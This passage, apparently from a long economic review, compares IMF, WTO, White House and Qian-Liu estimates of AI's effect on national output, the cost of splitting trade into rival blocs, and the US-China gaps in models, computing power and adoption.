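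Leicht suggests that countries offer land, electricity or money for American data centres in return for guaranteed use of the AI that runs there. The United States would find such a deal hard to break because it would lose computing power it had already paid for. But these countries would pay high fees and depend heavily on another country's technology, and the poorest countries have little to offer.

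Leading countries take less risk by helping late adopters than by sharing with a rival. Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing technology can draw a country into the race, but a country with an income of $4,200 per person is unlikely to enter it. The technology could still leak to a rival, and the leading countries can't use the computing power they give away.

Faster adoption also replaces workers sooner. The model calculates average income but not how it is distributed. If foreign companies own the machines, faster adoption could raise a country's GDP by far more than its people's income.

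## Estimates from governments and international bodies under open and divided trade

Most of the models so far leave out trade between countries. International organisations have estimated the gains from AI with models that include trade, and report results for named countries or income groups. They assume that AI will take over only a small part of human work, so their estimates of the gains range from about 1% to 15% of GDP over 10 to 15 years.

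### From exposed jobs to national output

Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, a working paper from the IMF, start from the productivity gain that AI might bring to one country and scale it to fit others. With the United States as the reference country, their formula is:

productivity gain = US gain × (preparedness × exposure) / (US preparedness × US exposure) × access

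- **Exposure** is the share of workers in occupations whose skills overlap with AI's abilities more than in the median occupation. In the United States this is 85% in sectors such as finance and information technology, 67% in sectors that trade little, such as health care, and 43% in farming, manufacturing and other traded goods. In low-income countries the figures are 72%, 47% and 17%.
- **Preparedness** is an IMF index for 174 countries. It combines digital infrastructure, skills and labour policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation. Singapore has the highest score in the paper's list (0.80), and Laos and Myanmar have the lowest (0.33).
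- **Access** is 1 if a country can get the chips, data and other technology it needs for AI, and lower if it can't.

Weighting each sector's exposure to AI by its share of GDP gives an overall exposure of about 66% for the United States, 41% for China and 39% for low-income countries. Multiplying these figures by preparedness scores of 0.77, 0.64 and 0.35 makes China's productivity gain 52% as large as the American gain, and that of low-income countries 27% as large. Cerutti and colleagues estimate the American gain over ten years at 1.5% in a low case, about twice Acemoglu's estimate, and 4.3% in a high case.

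They then enter these gains into a model of the world economy. Higher productivity makes investment more profitable, so firms add machines and output rises by more than productivity alone would imply. After ten years, GDP exceeds its level without AI by these amounts:

| Region | Preparedness | GDP gain, high case | GDP gain, low case |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.77 | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Other advanced economies | 0.73 | 4.7% | 1.6% |
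| EU and Switzerland | 0.68 | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 0.64 | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging markets in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 0.50 | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Emerging markets in Asia | 0.50 | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Low-income countries | 0.35 | 2.7% | 0.9% |

China is well prepared for AI, but many of its workers are in manufacturing, which has low exposure to it. Cerutti and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate may understate China's gain, since AI could also improve factory robots.

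The United States gains the most, but its share of world output rises only from 25.1% to about 25.4% in the high case. Even this small rise might not appear in figures converted at market exchange rates, because in the model the dollar loses some of its real value against other currencies. This happens because AI raises American productivity most in services that foreigners don't buy, such as education and health care, which makes those services cheaper relative to other goods.

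The formula assumes that a country with half the preparedness score gets half the productivity gain, all else equal. Preparedness probably matters, but the paper contains no test of whether the gain is proportional to it. The estimated differences between regions therefore depend on how the IMF built its index as well as on what AI can do.

In another scenario, emerging markets and low-income countries raise their preparedness. Emerging Asia's score, for example, rises from 0.50 to 0.63, the same as Malaysia's, and this increases the region's productivity gain by about a quarter. The gap with advanced economies narrows but doesn't close, because exposure stays the same. An OECD paper, *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025), also predicts smaller gains for poorer countries, because they have few knowledge-intensive services, where most of the gains from AI occur.

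### Losing access to chips and data

Cerutti and colleagues also consider a case where export restrictions and other barriers limit access to AI. They lower the access factor from 1 to 0.5 for low-income countries and for emerging markets other than China. This halves those countries' productivity gains and reduces their GDP gains by about 1 percentage point on average. The American gain is then more than three times that of low-income countries, compared with twice in the open case.

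Halving the restricted countries' productivity gain from AI removes only about a third of their output gain. If the effect is proportional, about a third of the output gain would remain even with no productivity gain, because AI's effects elsewhere would still reach them through trade and investment. The world loses only about 0.2% of its output, because the restricted countries produce about a fifth of the world's output.

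Advanced economies lose almost nothing in this scenario, partly because the model treats access as a number that scales a country's productivity rather than as a product that companies sell. Chipmakers and cloud companies therefore lose no customers when access falls. The scenario also leaves China with full access, although China is the main target of American controls on AI chips. It shows what third countries would lose from restrictions, but not what the United States and China would lose from a break with each other.

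### What catching up is worth

The *World Trade Report 2025* (2025), from the World Trade Organization (WTO), comes closer to comparing outcomes with and without cooperation. Its simulations run from 2025 to 2040 and differ in how far poorer countries catch up with richer ones. Cooperation here would mean helping poorer countries catch up.

In the model, firms buy AI services to do about 3% of the tasks that low-skilled workers did before and 7% to 9% of those that other workers did. This raises productivity. AI also makes trade cheaper by automating customs clearance, translating documents and helping firms manage supply chains.

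The WTO compares four scenarios:

- **Technology divergence:** poorer countries do not catch up.
- **Policy catch-up:** their digital infrastructure and related policies improve.
- **Technology catch-up:** they also become as productive as the leading country in the tasks that AI takes over.
- **AI catch-up:** their infrastructure improves and they become better at producing AI services themselves.

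The table gives the rise in GDP by 2040 compared with a world without AI:

| | Technology divergence | Policy catch-up | Technology catch-up | AI catch-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 12.0% | 12.2% | 13.2% | 12.2% |
| High-income economies | 13.7% | 12.2% | 12.4% | 12.2% |
| Middle-income economies | 10.6% | 12.4% | 14.1% | 12.5% |
| Low-income economies | 7.6% | 11.0% | 15.3% | 11.0% |
| Exporters of AI services | 13.8% | 13.0% | 13.6% | 13.0% |
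| Importers of AI services | 10.7% | 11.5% | 13.0% | 11.5% |

Full catch-up doubles the gain of low-income countries and adds 1.2 percentage points to the world's gain. But high-income countries gain 1.3 points less than they would if the others stayed behind, probably because stronger competitors push down their export prices and leave them with less income to invest. High-income countries are still 12.4% richer than without AI, so they have a reason to oppose catch-up only if they compare it with staying ahead.

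Rich countries lose only when poorer countries improve their infrastructure. When poorer countries then also learn to use AI as productively as the leader, every income group gains, including rich countries. Since world output is higher, poorer countries could in principle compensate rich ones for the loss from the infrastructure improvements and still be better off.

In the WTO's model, learning to produce AI adds almost nothing to a country's gains, because the country can import AI services as easily as other digital services and the AI industry remains a small part of the economy. Most of the benefit comes from using AI, so exporters of AI services gain only slightly more than importers once technology has spread. In the race models, by contrast, being the first to build AGI brings a large prize.

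This result depends on open trade, which all four scenarios assume. Even in the WTO's divergence scenario, where poor countries fail to catch up, trade between rival blocs continues. If a foreign government could cut off AI services, as Leicht fears, a country would have a much stronger reason to build its own.

#### More trade, and what it carries

AI raises world trade by 34% to 37% in these simulations, almost three times as much as it raises GDP. *Harnessing AI for inclusive growth* (Bacchetta, Bekkers and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to cheaper trade, growth in AI services sold across borders, and faster productivity growth in the industries that trade most.

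Trade may also spread knowledge. The WTO finds that when two countries trade 10% more in services that can be delivered digitally, inventors in one cite the other's AI patents 2.6% more often. This is a correlation, and it might arise because countries with similar industries both trade more and cite each other more. If trade does spread knowledge, restricting it slows the catch-up that the best scenario depends on.

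Some of the trade barriers are in the countries that need AI most. On a WTO index of trade policies that affect AI, middle-income economies are the most restrictive on average. Some low-income economies have committed only to keep tariffs on the goods needed for AI below 45%. These governments could make chips and servers cheaper on their own by lowering their barriers.

The IMF and WTO also measure exposure differently. Cerutti and colleagues count every occupation with above-median exposure, and cite estimates that up to 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 26% in low-income countries are highly exposed. The WTO counts only the top 30% of the exposure index, and finds that 30% of jobs in high-income economies and 5% in low-income ones are exposed. Rich countries are therefore about twice as exposed as poor ones by the IMF's count, and six times as exposed by the WTO's. Using the WTO's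 stricter definition in the IMF's formula would produce much larger differences between countries.

### When trading blocs separate

Economists had already estimated the cost of splitting the world economy before they began to model AI. In a standard trade model, a country that stops importing loses access to cheaper or better foreign goods. Costas Arkolakis, Arnaud Costinot and Andrés Rodríguez-Clare showed in 2012 that in many such models the share of real income lost is

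1 − d^(1/ε)

where d is the share of spending that went to domestic goods before the break, and ε measures how readily buyers switch between suppliers. If d is 0.7 and ε is 5, the country loses about 7% of its income. The loss happens once and does not grow.

In *The Impact of Geopolitical Conflicts on Trade, Growth, and Innovation*, Carlos Góes and Eddy Bekkers (2022) also model how ideas spread through trade. Firms learn from the products they buy, so a country's technology improves faster if it buys from advanced suppliers. Cutting trade therefore slows technological progress, and the loss grows every year. If growth fell from 2.5% to 2% a year, for example, income after 20 years would be another 9% lower.

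A simplified version shows that poor countries lose most when trade stops. Suppose that how much firms can learn depends on the average technology of their suppliers. A poor country with a technology level of 1 buys 70% of its inputs at home and 30% from an advanced bloc with a level of 5, so the average is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.2. If trade stops, the average falls to 1, and its firms lose more than half of what they could learn from. The advanced bloc buys only 5% of its inputs from the poor country, so its average rises from 4.8 to 5. It still pays more for some goods, but it loses hardly any ideas.

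Góes and Bekkers model a world divided into an Eastern and a Western bloc by how similar countries' foreign policies are, with very costly trade between the blocs. Some regions lose more than 10% of their welfare, and the losses are largest in lower-income regions, which lose contact with more advanced suppliers. When the model leaves out the spread of ideas, the losses are much smaller and more alike across regions.

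IMF economists have reached figures of a similar size. *Sizing Up the Effects of Technological Decoupling* (Diego Cerdeiro and colleagues, 2021) estimates that a breakdown of trade in high-technology goods and services alone would reduce GDP by around 5% in many economies. *Geoeconomic Fragmentation and the Future of Multilateralism* (Shekhar Aiyar and colleagues, 2023) reviews estimates of the losses from a more general breakdown of trade, which range from 0.2% to 7% of world GDP. With technological decoupling, the loss reaches 8% to 12% in some countries.

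Losses of this size would cancel much of the gain from AI in the WTO's simulations, but we cannot simply subtract one from the other because the decoupling models describe economies without advanced AI. A split might also reduce the gain from AI itself, because countries would lose access to foreign chips and AI services. No estimate described here simulates the WTO's AI scenarios in a world of separate blocs. The closest is the IMF's restricted-access scenario, but it assumes that ordinary trade continues.

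The decoupling models also leave out why governments restrict trade. A government that fears an AI-powered attack may accept a loss of several percent of GDP to slow a rival. A poorer country has a reason to avoid joining either bloc, since it would bear a large part of the losses from a rivalry it did not start.

### The White House's case for leadership

The White House treats AI as a contest that the United States can win. Its two publications of 2026 argue in nearly the same way that, if AI makes countries' economies diverge as the Industrial Revolution did, the United States could pull ahead because it leads in most measures of investment, performance and adoption.

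The Council of Economic Advisers does not estimate the size of such a divergence. It lists nine studies of AI's effect on GDP, five for the United States and four for the world, all of which compare an economy that has AI with one that does not. Because none compares an American lead with a world in which other countries have equally good AI, they cannot be used to estimate the value of that lead.

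In the closest study in the list, Alonso and colleagues estimate gains of 4.7% to 19.5% for the United States. The top of that range comes from a case in which AI replaces unskilled workers and poor countries fall behind. But rich countries pull ahead in their model because of high wages, so the United States would get this gain even without better AI than other countries.

The WTO's scenarios give a rough estimate of what a lead is worth. High-income economies gain 13.7% if poorer ones stay behind and 12.4% if they catch up fully, so the lead is worth 1.3% of GDP by 2040, about a tenth of what high-income economies gain from AI. For exporters of AI services, whose position is closer to that of the United States, the difference is only 0.2 points. These figures are for a lead over poorer countries. One rich country's lead over another, or over China, could be worth more or less.

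According to the Council, AI-related investment raised GDP at an annual rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025. This, too, is weaker evidence against the lowest estimates in the Council's list than it seems, because it measures the effect of spending on data centres and equipment, which adds to GDP while construction continues. Most of the listed studies estimate how much more an economy can produce once it uses AI. A building boom could be large even if that later gain turned out to be small.

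The White House also notes that members of the Pax Silica partnership grew 2.5% a year from late 2022 to autumn 2025, compared with 1.1% for the G7 countries. The partnership was launched in December 2025, so membership cannot explain the difference. The United States and Japan are in both groups.

The White House's recommended policies could raise American output whether or not other countries fall behind. The Council estimates that deregulation could add 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points to annual growth for two decades, or 6% to 17% to GDP by 2045. Energy policies could add another 0.3% to 1.2% by 2035. These estimates compare the United States with and without the policies. The United States could adopt the same policies and get the same gains while cooperating with its rivals on AI.

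The White House wants the United States to dominate through technology exports, but these exports also help other countries use AI, which is where the WTO finds most of the benefit. The European Union, for example, has promised to buy $40 billion of American AI chips. Such sales bring in revenue and may make buyers dependent on American suppliers. Middle-income countries already accounted for half of the world's use of generative AI in 2024, according to figures cited by the Council, while low-income countries accounted for less than 1%. If AI causes a divergence, it may be greater between countries that use AI widely and those that don't than between the United States and other advanced economies.

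### If AI replaced labour altogether

Both White House publications set AGI aside as outside their scope, and the IMF and WTO models would need major changes to cover it.

If AI could do every job, exposure would be 100% in every country. The IMF's formula would then give China 83% of the American productivity gain instead of 52%, and low-income countries 45% instead of 27%. Taken literally, the formula implies that full automation would make the gains more equal between countries, which is the opposite of what Latham-Proença finds for late adopters.

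The formula gives this result because it describes a single rise in productivity. Full automation could instead raise the growth rate, and differences between countries would then compound. Suppose AI added 16 percentage points to American growth, as in Latham-Proença's central case, and 45% as much to growth in low-income countries. American growth would rise by almost 9 points more than theirs, enough to double the income gap about every eight years.

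AGI would also change what makes a country prepared. The IMF's index includes workers' skills, which would matter less if machines could supply them. Cheap electricity, low interest rates and a government that can build quickly would matter more, and the index covers these poorly or not at all.

AGI might lower wages instead of raising them. In the WTO's simulations, real wages rise for every group of workers, although the return on capital rises by about 14% relative to wages. But the WTO warns that medium-skilled and high-skilled workers would lose jobs and real income if the AI industry grew beyond what its scenarios assume. *Through the looking glass*, a WTO staff paper by Bekkers, Humphreys and colleagues (2025) that uses similar scenarios, also finds that the effects on income distribution depend on how fast AI grows in the long run. AGI would be far beyond the range of either set of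 simulations.

The finding that countries need not produce their own AI might not hold either, because it depends partly on the AI industry being small. If AI did most of the work, payments for it could be a large part of every importing country's output, and it would matter a lot who received them. The IMF's model has no foreign ownership, so it could not account for American companies collecting the profits from factories in Germany or Kenya.

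The argument that ideas travel with goods would still apply, and would become stronger for countries behind the frontier. In the simplified example, if the advanced bloc's technology rose from 5 to 50 while the poor country's stayed at 1, the average level of the poor country's suppliers would be 15.7. A break in trade would then remove 94% of what its firms could learn from, instead of 55%. The advanced bloc might lose less than it would today, because its AI could rediscover much of what foreign suppliers know, though the bloc would still need their minerals and machines.

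## The United States and China: a simulation and the measured gaps

Qian and Liu (2025), in *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness*, simulate how AI affects China and the United States, both as a tool that makes people and firms more productive, which is how the IMF and the WTO treat it, and as a producer of goods and services by itself. They find that the United States stays ahead while AI only assists workers, but that China narrows the gap once AI works independently, and may eventually close it. In the simulation, the two countries do not trade, copy each other's technology or react to each other, so it covers neither cooperation nor rivalry.

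### Five models of the two economies

The first model has no AI. Output depends on workers and capital:

Y = φ × N^α × R^(1 − α)

N is the number of workers, R is the stock of capital, and φ (phi) is how efficiently a country uses them. The exponent α is labour's share of income here, about 0.59 in both countries.

In the second model, AI agents assist workers. They take up part of the capital, R_A, and leave the rest, R_H, for people, but they also make people more productive:

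Y = φ × N^α × R_H^(1 − α) × [1 + γ × (R_A / R_H)^β × (1 + δ × s)^β]

Qian and Liu set γ (gamma), the strength of AI's help, at 0.55 because programmers in an experiment worked 55.8% faster with an AI coding tool. The exponent β (beta) is 0.35, so AI capital has diminishing returns. AI's maturity, s, rises towards 1 along an S-shaped curve. δ (delta) is 0.2, so fully mature AI uses its capital 20% more effectively.

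The third model adds a network effect by multiplying output by 1 + η × (A / N)², where A is the number of agents. In the fourth, agents produce on their own:

Y = φ_H × N^α × [(1 − w) × R]^(1 − α) + φ_A × A^α × [w × R × (1 + δ × s)]^(1 − α)

The first term is the output of people and the second that of agents, who use a share w of the capital. The fifth model applies the network effect to the agents' output. Qian and Liu use these inputs:

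| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 770 million | 159 million |
| Capital in 2019 | $99.6 trillion | $69.1 trillion |
| Efficiency of people (φ_H) | 90 | 532 |
| Efficiency of AI (φ_A) | 483 | 688 |
| AI agents at the start | 149.5 million | 44.5 million |
| New agents each year | 5 million | 1.5 million |
| Share of capital that independent AI uses (w) | 5% | 15% |

Without AI, China produces $9.0 trillion and the United States $15.9 trillion. AI assistance hardly changes the ratio, because the second model's formula raises both countries' output by about 22% at the start and 23% to 24% once AI matures. Network effects add less than 1%, even after 20 years.

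China does better in the fourth model because it has more agents. Qian and Liu compare the two countries with AI using 15% of capital in both, although their stated input for China is 5%. Chinese output then starts at 88% of American output and reaches 97% after 20 years. If the same trends continued, China would overtake the United States after almost 30 years.

### What the inputs decide

Qian and Liu then consider two improvements for China. In the first, the number of agents that China adds each year rises by 20% over two decades. They base this on China's growing purchases of industrial robots. In the second, Chinese AI becomes as efficient as American AI, because the average gap between the two countries' best models on four tests shrank from 21.7% to 3.4% during 2024. Putting these changes into the fourth model's formula gives:

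| AI's share of capital | Change for China | Chinese output after 20 years (US = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 15% in both countries | none | 97 |
| 15% in both countries | adds agents faster | 99 |
| 15% in both countries | AI as efficient as American AI | 122 |
| 5% in China, 15% in the US | none | 78 |
| 5% in China, 15% in the US | AI as efficient as American AI | 94 |

In the simulation, China overtakes the United States only if its AI becomes as efficient as American AI and also receives 15% of China's capital. Faster growth in the number of agents has little effect, since it gives China only about 4% more agents after 20 years. A Chinese model that matches an American one on a test does not necessarily produce as much from the same capital.

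The 15% comes from the share of Chinese companies that had adopted generative AI in 2023. Treating it as a share of capital would mean that AI uses $15 trillion of capital in China. One of the country's largest AI data centres cost $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), so $15 trillion would pay for more than 2,300 like it.

Qian and Liu also count each person who uses a chatbot at work as an agent that can produce without a person. For China, they multiply the country's 230 million users of generative AI by 65%, the share of survey respondents whose organisations regularly used it. For the United States, they multiply the number of workers by the 28% who had used it in their jobs.

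Qian and Liu estimate the efficiency of these agents from economic growth between 2010 and 2019. They calculate what people would have produced in 2019 with 90% of that year's capital and the efficiency of 2010, and attribute the rest of the output to AI. AI's share is then about 40% of Chinese output and 30% of American output in 2019, three years before the release of ChatGPT. Most of that output must have come from better technology, skills and management, and part of the growth appears to be inflation. The share is larger for China because its economy grew faster in those years.

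The simulation therefore gives little reason to expect China to overtake the United States. Current data are more informative about how many agents each country could run and how well they would work.

### How far Chinese models trail

The best evidence on diffusion comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The leading ones are Chinese, so their lag behind closed American models is a rough measure of China's lag. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score as an open-weight model on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days before that date. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November, and it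 grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Most other measures give a longer lag. The research organisation Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its own index of general ability. In cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart (2026, *The Epoch Brief*) reported a lag of six to seven months in October, before the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. Britain's AI Security Institute measured four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). *How far behind are open models?* gives four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers tune their models to tests they can see.

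The choice of test can matter even more. On Raschka's index, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the frontier in July 2024. But in SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, the same model had only just caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was more than a year old. All these comparisons leave out private models, so the real lag behind American laboratories is probably longer.

A lag of three to nine months fits Gan's assumption that the follower is six months behind, and the shorter head starts in RAND's leader and follower model, which range from three months to two years. The data are less clear about whether the gap tends to shrink or grow by itself, which RAND's model represents by λ_x. Raschka's lags for major releases since mid-2024 range from 64 to 175 days, with no obvious trend. If AI improves at a steady rate, a constant lag means a constant gap. But copying might be narrowing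 the gap while wider use of American AI keeps it from closing, and the strength of either effect can't be measured from the lag alone.

Forecasts disagree on whether the lag will shrink or grow. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months in the length of task they can handle, but that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could put Chinese models up to nine months behind.

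Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Sources disagree about how much China depends on it. Reuters reported in November 2026 that, according to one official, the US government sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The disagreement affects Gan's estimate of how long a pause could last, in which copying provides 81% of the follower's initial progress. If Chinese developers lost access to American models and still kept up, that figure would be too high for China. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an essay for Forethought, Parrack (2026) warns that distillation or the theft of model weights could wipe out much of the American lead overnight.

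Technology also spreads from China to the United States. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees criticised American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, for using Chinese open-weight models, according to the news site The Record. Many of these models run on American hardware, and Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that the chips and cloud services behind the American advantage also help Chinese models spread. When an American firm runs a downloaded Chinese model in Texas, the extra output counts in American GDP, and the developer may earn nothing from it. The race models leave this out because they let the follower gain from the leader's technology but not the leader from the follower's.

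### Who has the computing power

The gap in computing power is much larger than the gap in models. Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10% to China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The American share of new capacity rose to 78% in the first half of 2026 (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China has about 18% of the world's AI chips, but they are less powerful on average. Only three of the 60 or so largest AI data centres in operation or under construction are Chinese (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*).

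Qian and Liu cite a Chinese white paper with the opposite ranking, in which China has 39% of "intelligent computing capacity" and the United States 31%. Epoch AI's figures seem more reliable for advanced chips because they draw on customs records and almost all such chips pass through Taiwan for packaging.

The difference in spending is also large. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the 2026 spending plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion, an average of about $160 billion each. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to spend more than $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year.

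Total American spending is roughly 2% of GDP, although some of the money goes to data centres abroad. Sytsma's models use values of up to 10%, so current spending supports the lower part of their range. It is also well below the 8% that the leader needs before its lead starts to grow in one of the examples.

In those models, a country can always turn money into hardware, which is not true of China today. Epoch AI estimates that even if the Chinese chipmaker Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as China could supply in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as the American company Nvidia. More reinvestment would therefore not close the gap quickly unless Chinese chipmaking improved or the United States relaxed its export controls.

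RAND's model also starts with technology and hardware gaps of similar size. On its logarithmic scale, the actual hardware gap is about 2, twice what an average two-year head start produces, while China's AI models lag by only months. Starting the model from the actual gaps would give the United States a much stronger hardware loop and a smaller technological lead.

Gan's model assumes that computing power doubles every six months. Bogaart and colleagues find that quarterly additions to the world's capacity double about every nine months, so a pause could stay worthwhile for longer than Gan estimates. In Qian and Liu's model, the number of agents grows far more slowly, by 67% in 20 years, because the model adds a fixed number each year regardless of investment.

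#### When more chips mean more workers

Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times as much computing power as China and expects this to provide about nine times as many AI workers. Dan Wang's *America and China*, an essay in Freedom Frequency, puts the American lead at seven to one in computing power and six to nine months in models. In Qian and Liu's inputs, however, China has 3.4 times as many agents as the United States. If China had a ninth as many as the United States instead, its output in the fourth model would be 47% of the American level after 20 years, rather than 97%.

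The lead in chips matters little while agents are few, because China has almost five times as many human workers. Suppose that each agent does the work of one person and the United States always has nine times as many agents:

| American agents | Chinese agents | American workforce, people and agents (China = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0.21 |
| 90 million | 10 million | 0.32 |
| 900 million | 100 million | 1.2 |
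| 9 billion | 1 billion | 5.2 |

A lead in chips therefore becomes a lead in labour only when AI can replace people on a large scale, but it may affect research sooner. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. Speed increases less than computing power because research is hard to divide among more workers and experiments.

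Parrack concludes that the United States has room to slow its frontier research for safety. If China used half its computing power for research and the United States used the same amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left as China for everything else. The United States would therefore lose less economically by slowing down, but China would have less reason to agree, since an equal pace in research would leave the American advantage in deployment intact.

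### From a better model to more output

A country whose models lag by a few months would lose little if its firms could immediately turn each new model into output. In Latham-Proença's central case, a three-month delay would cost a country about 4% of its income, compared with 80% for a ten-year delay. The extra delay in turning models into output therefore affects income far more than the gap between the best American and Chinese models.

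To use a model, firms need hardware and have to change how they work. Qian and Liu cite a survey in which 83% of Chinese organisations and 65% of American ones regularly used generative AI, but only 19% in China and 24% in the United States had fully built it into their operations. Another source they cite puts adoption among Chinese companies at 15% in 2023. The difference probably reflects what each survey counts as adoption, as well as growth over time.

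These surveys predate the AI agents of 2026, and none measures output. They may also miss a Chinese advantage. *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (Zhou, 2026) reports favourable results for Chinese AI in the physical world, and China installs about half of the world's new industrial robots. China could therefore trail in office work and lead in factories, so the evidence on adoption does not support a single estimate of its lag.

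Small differences between models can also greatly affect what firms can do with them. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, argues that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up. Epoch AI's researchers gave six models 11 tasks from their own work, such as drafting short research reports, and let each model try each task once. Mantell and Stewart report that no model reliably met Epoch AI's standards. The best closed models did well on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, but open-weight models struggled even with those. Eleven tasks are a small sample, but the results suggest that a model four months behind on a general index can be much less useful.

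Better models may also make other work the bottleneck. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Demirer, Musolff and Yang had found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. People still have to decide what to build, check the code and find users for it. If other industries work the same way, a country that catches up in models may also have to catch up in these tasks before its output does.

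This result contradicts Qian and Liu's use of a coding experiment to set γ, the strength of AI's help, for the whole economy. The programmers' releases rose by a sixth as much as their coding activity. If γ were also a sixth of its original value, 0.09 instead of 0.55, AI would reduce output by more than 1% in the second model, because agents would use 15% of the capital and add too little output to make up for it.

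### Inputs that current data cannot test

The coding result seems to favour Jones and Tonetti's weak links, but it is compatible with other assumptions about labour substitution too. Suppose that software releases depend on coding and on everything else that goes into them, and that AI multiplies coding by 2.8 and releases by 1.3, as in the study. With an elasticity of substitution of one, coding would have a weight of 25% in production. With an elasticity of one half, it would have a weight of 36%. Both versions fit the data, but they give different results for larger increases in coding:

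| Coding activity multiplied by | Releases, elasticity of 1 | Releases, elasticity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 1.6 |

Researchers could narrow this down by following the same firms as AI improves. But AGI could also take over the checking, planning and selling that now limit releases, and then neither column would apply. Current bottlenecks are therefore weaker evidence about AGI, though they are good evidence against very fast growth from today's AI.

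The same problem affects the feedback from AI to AI research. Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher on Epoch AI's index in November 2026 than the trend predicted, but Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is only one data point. Even a clear acceleration in test scores would not show whether λ_x is positive for the economy as a whole, and λ_x may change once AI does most of the research.

Learning by doing (β in RAND's model) should be easier to study before AGI. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could pull ahead in agentic work if they train models directly on users' feedback. Researchers could compare how fast models improve at tasks where their developers have many users with how fast they improve where their developers have few.

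Reinvestment is the easiest of the three assumptions to observe today, but today's level may be a poor guide to the future. The 56% investment share behind Korinek and Suh's 18% growth depends on machines that earn high returns without workers, and households and governments have not yet seen such returns. China already invests a larger share of its output than the United States, so it might reinvest more of the gain from AGI if its firms can get the chips.
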